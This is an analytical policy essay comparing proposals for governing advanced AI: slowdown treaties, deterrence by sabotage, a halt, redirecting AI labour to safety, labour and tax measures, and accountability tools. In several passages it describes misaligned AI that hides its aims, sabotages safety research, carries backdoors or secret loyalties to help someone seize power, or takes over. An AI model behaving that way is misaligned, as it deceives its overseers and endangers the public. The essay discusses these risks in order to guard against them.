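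The slowdown lasts about a decade partly because of the remaining 1.5% of chips. The group calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, and after that the deal would no longer protect anyone. Treaties also break down (the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026), and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide.

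Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worries about what happens if the deal collapses. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the plan holds back software while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, the explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and 625 times faster in 2040. One that would take a year today would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

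The group's safeguard is to let each country destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. New American data centres would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, within easy reach of the rival. Davidson doubts that a government would give the order to attack. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. To stop either side from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. If a president hesitated for a few days, the attack might come too late.

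Davidson would start the other way round, by limiting new data centres and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add computing power later if they needed it, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that bigger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small models with clever but obscure designs. Despite this disagreement, he is sympathetic to Plan A as a whole. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, is less sympathetic and complains that the plan settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The group flatly denies this in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

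The plan's supporters give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. Kokotajlo still thinks every alternative is worse. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first, for example by making them use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research, and then invite China to do the same. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks this could work without a treaty at first because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

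### Deterrence without an agreement

Countries that can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a government that saw a rival approaching sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. They argue that the expectation of sabotage should deter each side from trying for dominance.

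Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they propose that governments say in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan.

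The strategy's main attraction is that it needs no treaty. But a government would have to decide when to act by guessing what is happening inside another country's laboratories. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could estimate the company's speed-up only loosely, and spies would usually know much less. A government that overestimated a nuclear-armed rival's progress might attack it needlessly, and one that underestimated it would act too late. Sabotage is also better at delaying a project than ending it, and it does nothing to make AI safer in the country that carries it out.

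### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals, and that an AI can behave well while it has different aims. A superintelligence with such aims, they argue, would have reasons to take the resources people live on, and people couldn't stop it. Researchers can practise only on AI too weak to do this, so their methods would have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough, because they couldn't correct a mistake.

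Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban now, without waiting for a trigger. Anyone with more than a small number of advanced chips would have to keep them under international supervision. They suggest a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024, about as many as one server holds. Publishing research on more efficient AI methods would also be illegal, because those methods would let people do more with hidden chips. If a country refused the ban and built a large data centre, other countries would have to be willing to destroy the data centre.

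*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides the full legal text of a draft treaty based on a similar idea. The drafters admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

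The disagreement with the slower plans is largely about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, continuing carefully makes people safer, and a complete halt would stop much of the learning. Kokotajlo is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares here, and thinks a clever misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so ordinary trial and error could miss the failure that matters most. His group still prefers Plan A, because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so and lead to a more dangerous race. The group concedes that a halt would be better if the treaty were likely to last and stronger AI taught researchers little about safety.

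Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi notes that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. Governments could also prepare to halt AI development without deciding to do so, by tracking chips, passing the necessary laws and agreeing on inspections. People who doubt the argument for an immediate ban could still support these preparations.

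### What to do with the time

A slowdown helps only if people use it well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra presents her plan to redirect AI labour to safety and defence during crunch time as a way to make a pause less all-or-nothing. By default, almost 100% of AI labour would go into making stronger AI. A full pause would reduce that to zero, but many shares in between are possible. She would like the transition from automated research to superintelligence to take ten or twenty years instead of one.

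OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that they will use AI to help make later AI safe. As of October 2025, Cotra knew of none that had said what share of its AI labour would go to this work at the critical time. She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies assign too little of that labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 of them on safety because its rivals would be close behind. Even an explicit promise may not prevent this. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligence, but it broke up the team in charge less than a year later.

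A legal minimum for safety research would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to decide what counts, and much safety research also makes models more useful. Cotra would rather have companies regularly report the share they devote to it and raise that share in stages, so that they don't have to reorganise everything during a crisis. The AI might also secretly do bad work, and Cotra points out that a misaligned system would have as much reason to sabotage defences against bioweapons as to sabotage alignment research.

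In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest tying this kind of shift to a threshold. The government would define in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to be dangerous, and a company that crossed that line would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that slowing down is worthwhile, so for now they recommend only preparations that have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous.

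### If superintelligence is far off, or a country refuses

| Proposal | Must people believe that superintelligence is near? | Can they undo it if it isn't? | Does it work if a major country refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests | No | Mostly | Yes, for models released at home |
| Waiting period | No, but they must expect AI to speed up its own development | Yes, easily | Only while the lead over that country lasts |
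| Plan A | Yes, or at least that it could be | Only partly | Not if it is the United States or China |
| Deterrence | Governments must believe that a rival is close | Not after an attack | Yes |
| Halt | No, but they must think it would be deadly and might be near | In law, yes | Only if others force it to comply |
| Redirecting AI labour | They must expect automated research soon | Yes | Partly, since better defences still help |

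Compulsory tests are the easiest of these proposals to justify to a sceptic, because hacking and biological weapons are dangerous even if superintelligence never comes. If the tests kept finding nothing, legislators would also have evidence for relaxing them. A halt wouldn't produce such evidence, because stronger models would never be trained and tested. It could also delay AI-designed drugs, which would irreversibly harm patients who needed them in the meantime.

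A country could leave Plan A, but it couldn't make published algorithms secret again or easily move its data centres back home. The capability ceiling itself would do little harm if AI never got near it. Alexander admits that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

A refusal by the United States to join a treaty would do more damage than a refusal by China, although most discussion of holdouts is about China. The leading companies are American, and Trump has already rejected a slowdown. A treaty without the United States would leave out the developers it most needed to cover, and China could then do little except develop its own AI faster or threaten sabotage. The AI Futures Project also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which have the most influence in Washington.

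Plan A, a halt and Amodei's proposed agreement with China all depend on checking how other countries are using their chips. Governments could pay for the equipment to do this now without committing to any of these plans. If the equipment takes one to two years to develop, a government that waited until the start of Cotra's one-year crunch time would get it only as that year ended, or later.

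## Proposals to prepare the economy, government and public debate

Testing models and slowing their development would give societies more time, but people would still have to prepare workplaces, courts and governments for AI. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known. He said the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weyl, Evans and White write that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, only a tiny fraction goes to preparing society for it. They call this preparation "reverse alignment" because it adapts institutions to AI, whereas alignment usually means adapting AI to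 people.

The principles give less guidance than the Pope suggests, though. Nearly everyone agrees that a society should look after people who lose their jobs to AI, but that doesn't settle whether to top up their wages, retrain them or give them shares.

### Work and income

The cheapest proposal is to measure AI's effect on jobs. Amodei wants governments to track job losses from AI much more closely, since they hold records that companies don't. In June 2026 he warned that lasting job loss may be intrinsic to the technology, but Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, had seen no significant effect on American jobs so far, according to Fortune (2026). Both could be right, and better data would show if lasting job losses began. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told senators in July that statisticians should link what firms report about AI to their actual hiring and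 wages, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). Members of both parties have also proposed a commission on AI and the economy. MeriTalk reports that it would deliver its first findings within seven months, which is more than half of Ajeya Cotra's one-year crunch time.

Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and can find only a worse-paid one. Until 2022 the United States had a scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000.

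Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 can either take a job at $40,000 now or wait six months for one at $48,000. Unemployment benefit replaces about half the old wage, or $12,500 over the six months. Over two years, the choices compare as follows:

| | Take $40,000 now | Wait for $48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $80,000 | $72,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | None | $12,500 |
| Total without wage insurance | $80,000 | $84,500 |
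| Wage insurance | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Total with wage insurance | $90,000 | $86,000 |

Wage insurance makes it worthwhile to start at once. The government gains too, because it pays $10,000 instead of $12,500 and collects tax on more wages. But after two years, the worker who waited earns $8,000 a year more, so the scheme could leave people stuck in worse jobs.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with slightly younger ones. Eligibility for wage insurance raised workers' chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years and raised their earnings over four years by more than $18,000. The researchers found no sign that eligible workers took worse jobs, and they estimate that the scheme more than paid for itself. Evaluations in Canada and Germany were less encouraging,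 though workers in both countries faced obstacles, such as Canada's 26-week deadline for finding full-time work.

These results may not carry over to AI. The American scheme paid only about 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021. In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same researchers warn that under a larger scheme employers might offer lower wages because the government would top them up. The old limits would also exclude many office workers, such as a programmer whose pay fell from $140,000 to $90,000. Officials would struggle to show that someone had lost a job because of AI rather than a recession or poor management. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that Congress might cover all laid-off workers or use signs such as mass layoffs and shrinking occupations to decide who qualifies.

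Retention incentives pay employers to keep staff, but much of the money goes to jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a firm with 100 workers plans to cut ten, and a tax credit of $5,000 for each worker it keeps persuades it to cut only five. The credit costs $475,000, or $95,000 for each job saved. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) would limit the credit to firms that move workers into substantially different roles. This would reduce the waste, though Anthropic accepts that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Changing the tax rules on training would be simpler. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposal Anthropic has publicised, points out that American firms can write off an AI system immediately but face restrictions on deducting the cost of training people.

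Retraining is the more familiar proposal, and Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would create a board to support it. Government training programs have a mixed record in the United States. Dynan and colleagues find that short courses tied to employers' needs work better, but no course helps if employers don't need the people it trains.

### Paying people when there is less work

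If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a universal basic income or capital accounts, which give everyone investments of their own. He suggests funding long-term support by taxing AI companies or capital gains. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. The country could probably afford this only during the kind of economic boom that would make it necessary, and only if the government could tax the gains.

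It might not be able to. In one scenario in the same paper, AI adds a percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of Americans as returns on capital. Federal debt ends up 49% of GDP lower than it would otherwise have been. If the same people received some of that income as wages, the reduction would be 94% of GDP, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

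The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, therefore want to tax consumption more and labour less. They would tax chatbots and other AI services that people buy for themselves, but not robots, data centres or the AI that businesses use in production, because this would discourage investment and slow growth. They would reconsider if AI systems began to run companies by themselves and reinvested most of the proceeds. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

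Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress have proposed a more direct tax on large AI companies, based on their revenue or the tokens their models process. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate would rise automatically with unemployment and that the money would create jobs in construction, infrastructure and care. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Casar compares this to the public works of the 1930s. The automatic rate is a good idea because Congress wouldn't have to agree on an increase during a crisis. But if the tax falls on AI that businesses use, it will slow adoption. Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid that, though it is what some supporters of AI taxes want.

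Capital accounts need to be opened early because they take time to grow. At 5% a year, $5,000 grows to about $6,400 in five years and $21,600 in thirty, so an account opened shortly before mass unemployment would help little unless its investments soared. Anthropic wants to expand such accounts now and let them hold shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood regard a public fund with similar shares as insurance, since its returns would be modest if AI stalled and large if AI transformed the economy. This slightly understates the risk, because shares bought at a price that assumes success can lose most of their value if AI stalls.

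Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5% it would open the accounts and offer wage insurance, and at about 10% it would extend unemployment benefits automatically. If unemployment passed all historical peaks, it would consider a basic income and new taxes. This trigger is weak because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the scenario above, unemployment rises by only two percentage points while the share of people in the labour force falls by four. Starting from 5%, unemployment would reach 7%, which is too low to trigger the extended benefits. Anthropic also wants governments to watch participation and wages, but it sets no thresholds for them.

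Governments also need working systems to deliver the money. During the pandemic, many American states took months to pay emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. India built a digital identity and payment system that lets the government pay people directly, but Weyl and colleagues point out that failed identity checks have denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest people. Such systems take years to build and test, and are useful in any recession. In slides for a 2026 talk, Korinek says the challenge of distributing income is most severe between countries. A country with no AI companies can't tax their profits, and about half the world's population has no social protection.

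### A more capable government

Officials can't get much help from advanced AI if their own rules bar it from their computers. Departments would need models that run on systems cleared for confidential papers, and contracts that let them switch quickly to better ones. They should probably have more than one supplier, since a model can become unavailable within hours, as Fable did in June. Forethought suggests that groups working on large strategic questions reserve computing power and priority access to future models now. It thinks getting good AI advice on such questions three to six months sooner could matter a great deal.

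Access is of limited use without people who can tell good advice from bad. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Weyl and colleagues want legislatures to rebuild their own analytical capacity so that they set the terms on which the executive uses AI. A new office might take a few years to hire good staff. Temporary exchanges are faster, with technologists working in government and civil servants working in laboratories. A US law has supported exchanges between government and research institutions for decades. But some of these experts will be regulating companies they hope to work for.

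Amodei also wants governments to approve new drugs faster. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe, and he expects AI to overload that process with new candidates. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would convince them to accept AI predictions of toxicity or the right dose in place of some experiments. They could draft such standards within a year or two, and these would be useful even if AI improved only modestly.

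Better drugs would also need smaller trials. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But a smaller trial is less likely to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 2,000 people taking the drug has an 86% chance of including at least one case, and a trial with 500 has a 39% chance. Regulators who accept smaller trials should therefore watch patients more closely after approval.

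Crisis plans cost even less. Officials can fix the gaps that RAND's games exposed, such as the lack of a list of vulnerable infrastructure, before a crisis happens. A useful plan specifies what triggers it, who decides, which law gives them the power and when that power ends. Anthropic proposes a small government unit that would track AI through the economy, test whether institutions could absorb a shock and warn officials when they needed to respond. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that New York City's comptroller has already published scenarios for AI's effect on the city's finances. Officials can write a first plan in months, but they also have to rehearse it and pay to fix the problems they find, which Britain mostly failed to do after its 2016 flu exercise.

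### Keeping power accountable

Better AI could also help a government oppress people. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and Amodei fears that a fully automated drone army would obey them. He wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. Weapons used abroad would have to respond to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers as well as to their commanders. For example, judges or a legal review panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.

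The switch protects nobody if a president can choose the panel, and an enemy who gained control of the switch could disable an army. A weapon trained to recognise legitimate authority might misidentify it during a coup, when people disagree about who is in charge. The domestic ban is simpler and could become law within a year if Congress wanted it, but a government that already owned such weapons might ignore it. The ban is still worth having, because troops and officials would know in advance that an order to use the weapons at home was illegal.

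Much of the danger could come from ordinary administration. Weyl and colleagues argue that the effort of building a case has always protected people from meritless or vindictive investigations. If an office that could investigate 50 people a year can investigate 5,000 with AI, it has the capacity to harass its critics. They want permanent records of government decisions made with AI, so that legislators and the public can check them. Amodei would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies, and would give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them. That gap in privacy law is older than modern AI, so closing it makes sense even if AI progress stops.

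These rules don't help if the AI is secretly loyal to someone. A developer, spy or official could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help one person take power. Forethought proposes an independent organisation that would audit models for sabotage and backdoors, and a legal duty for companies to show that their best models have no hidden goals. Audits could start within months, but passing one wouldn't prove that a model has no backdoors or hidden goals.

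Forethought also suggests a coalition of AI researchers who would agree to act together if their employers crossed certain lines, such as by building a model that would assist a blatant seizure of power. These researchers are very hard to replace today, but they will lose most of their leverage once AI can do their work. The coalition is therefore one of the clearer cases of a proposal that would be much less effective if delayed.

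### Tools for reasoning and bargaining

Several of Forethought's other projects use AI to improve public debate. One is a reliability tracker, which would collect a public figure's factual claims, predictions and promises and score them against what happened. Its main benefit would be that politicians and commentators would be more careful if they knew someone would check. They could game it by predicting only the obvious, so a good tracker would compare each prediction with what other people expected at the time.

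AI can check facts quickly, but people may not believe the result. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, partly addresses this by favouring corrections that win support from people who usually disagree. Weyl and colleagues report that these notes roughly halve the resharing of the posts they annotate. AI could draft the notes, as long as people from different sides still judged them. Taiwan has used a similar principle in public consultations since about 2014, with a program called Pol.is that groups participants by their opinions and identifies statements with support in every group. The government later placed permanent participation officers in its ministries.

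Forethought would also like a public service that gives AI forecasts on request, and a planning tool that works out the likely consequences of different policies. Developers could build versions of both with existing models. The forecasting service would be most useful for questions that resolve within months, because users could see how often it was right. Forecasts about the 2040s would look precise, but nobody could check them for years.

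The negotiation tools could help rivals who don't trust each other. Two governments could each tell an AI intermediary the smallest share of superintelligence's benefits they would accept. The intermediary would report only whether the two shares added up to less than the whole, so neither side would learn the other's figure. A similar system could check compliance with a treaty without revealing military or trade secrets. Both governments would have to trust the model and the computers it ran on, which is a strong reason to get the audits for hidden loyalties working first.

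Forethought puts independent evaluation of AI character at the top of its list. Character here means traits such as honesty, concern for others and willingness to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators would hold long conversations with a model, watch how it behaves among other AI systems and compare the results with the company's published description of how the model should act. They could also criticise that description, for example on whether a model should follow obsolete or illegitimate laws. The work can start quickly because anyone can test a model that is on sale, but evaluators can test models a company keeps for its own use only if the company gives them access.

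### Digital minds and resources in space

An AI that has hidden goals but isn't strong enough to take over might reveal them in return for something it wants. Forethought therefore proposes an organisation that would make deals with AI systems, hold the promised money or computing power in trust, and never lie to them. It would start with small deals to build a reputation. Nobody knows whether a model would understand such a promise, believe it or care about it. The project would also be mostly pointless if AI never becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

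In the same October speech, Pope Leo warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The deals needn't do this. American law lets people leave money in trust for a pet's care, and the trustee is responsible for spending it properly even though the pet is not a legal person. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) also avoid the question of personhood in *The Digital Gorilla*, arguing that law should treat some AI systems as centres of power that need checks and balances, whether or not they are conscious. If AI systems can suffer, however, a trust is not enough, and legislators would have to decide what people owe them.

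Forethought is less sure that space governance is urgent, because space may matter only late in an intelligence explosion. It still proposes a small think tank on AI and space. Companies may put data centres in orbit, and somebody has to make sure their home countries' AI rules still apply there. Forethought's more speculative ideas include carefully reviewing everything launched beyond Earth orbit and dividing the Solar System's resources equally among everyone alive, with some set aside for later generations. The rules on data centres would be useful even without superintelligence, but dividing the Solar System's resources could wait.

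### Societal resilience as common ground

AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes a debate between people who consider AI a normal technology and those who expect it to replace most workers. Neither side takes the other's predictions seriously, so they argue about whether to retrain people or pay them a basic income. A programme of societal resilience lets them put off that argument. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they expect ordinary accidents and misuse. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can support much of the same programme, because better cyberdefences, disease surveillance and benefit systems would help then too.

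The building times below are rough estimates, and assume that the necessary law has already passed.

| Proposal | Time to build | Worth having without superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Better labour statistics | Months to two years | Yes |
| Wage insurance | About a year | Yes, on the American evidence |
| Retention credits | About a year | Doubtful |
| Capital accounts | A year or two to open, decades to grow | Yes, if the country wants wider ownership |
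| Basic income | Years, mostly for payment systems | Probably not at $15,000 a head |
| Secure AI for officials, and secondments | Months to two years | Yes |
| Standards for AI evidence on drugs | One to two years | Yes |
| Crisis plans | Months, then regular rehearsal | Yes |
| Limits on autonomous weapons and bulk data | Months for the rules, longer for reliable switches | Yes |
| Fact-checking, forecasting and negotiation tools | Months for a first version, years to earn trust | Yes |
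| Independent tests of AI character | Months | Yes |
| Deals with AI systems | A year or two | Little |

The agreement does not extend to measures that have real drawbacks in ordinary times. In 2025, according to Brookings, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. If AI is about to displace millions of people, laws like this give them time to adapt. Otherwise, they may mostly raise prices and protect people who already have the jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* recommends policies that governments can adjust and scale as the effects become clearer. Both sides could accept this in principle, but they would disagree about the scale.

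The deeper disagreement is about whether recovery is always possible. A country can recover from a cyberattack or a recession, but not, by definition, from a permanent loss of control to AI. People who fear that outcome therefore see resilience as an addition to testing and slowing AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to restricting who may have AI. Because resilience is popular, a government could also use it as an excuse, by funding retraining and disease surveillance and then saying that it has dealt with AI.

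### Losing control gradually

A society could adopt most of these proposals and still end up with less control over its own affairs. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this could happen without a coup or a hostile AI. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, institutions leave more decisions to AI. People then get less practice and become worse at making decisions and at challenging the ones AI makes, which gives institutions more reason to delegate. Elections continue, but elected officials mostly approve recommendations they can't evaluate.

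A benefits official who had to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. The official could do little more than click to approve them, even if each decision legally counted as one made by a person.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a right to contest decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. These dates depend on Sahoo's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Sahoo also gives too little weight to institutional resistance. Courts, unions and professions often resist delegation for their own reasons, and a legislature can take back a power it has given away, though this becomes harder if the people who used to do the work have retired and nobody has replaced them.

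The objection applies to some of the remedies too. Officials with excellent AI advice may stop thinking for themselves, and a public with reliable AI fact-checkers may stop checking facts itself. A basic income could leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs their labour or their taxes. Dynan and colleagues quote the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Patel, who argue that people who lose economic power will also lose political power, and that only spreading the ownership of capital can prevent this. Their argument favours capital accounts over cash payments, because a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate shares.

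Sahoo would protect budgets for long-term work from being diverted to each new crisis, and would require people to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI is faster. Requiring deliberation slows government on purpose, which is hard to sustain if a rival country doesn't do the same. Reviewers could also sign off on the AI's recommendations without exercising judgement. An agency could check for this by planting errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports already do by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that their security staff check.
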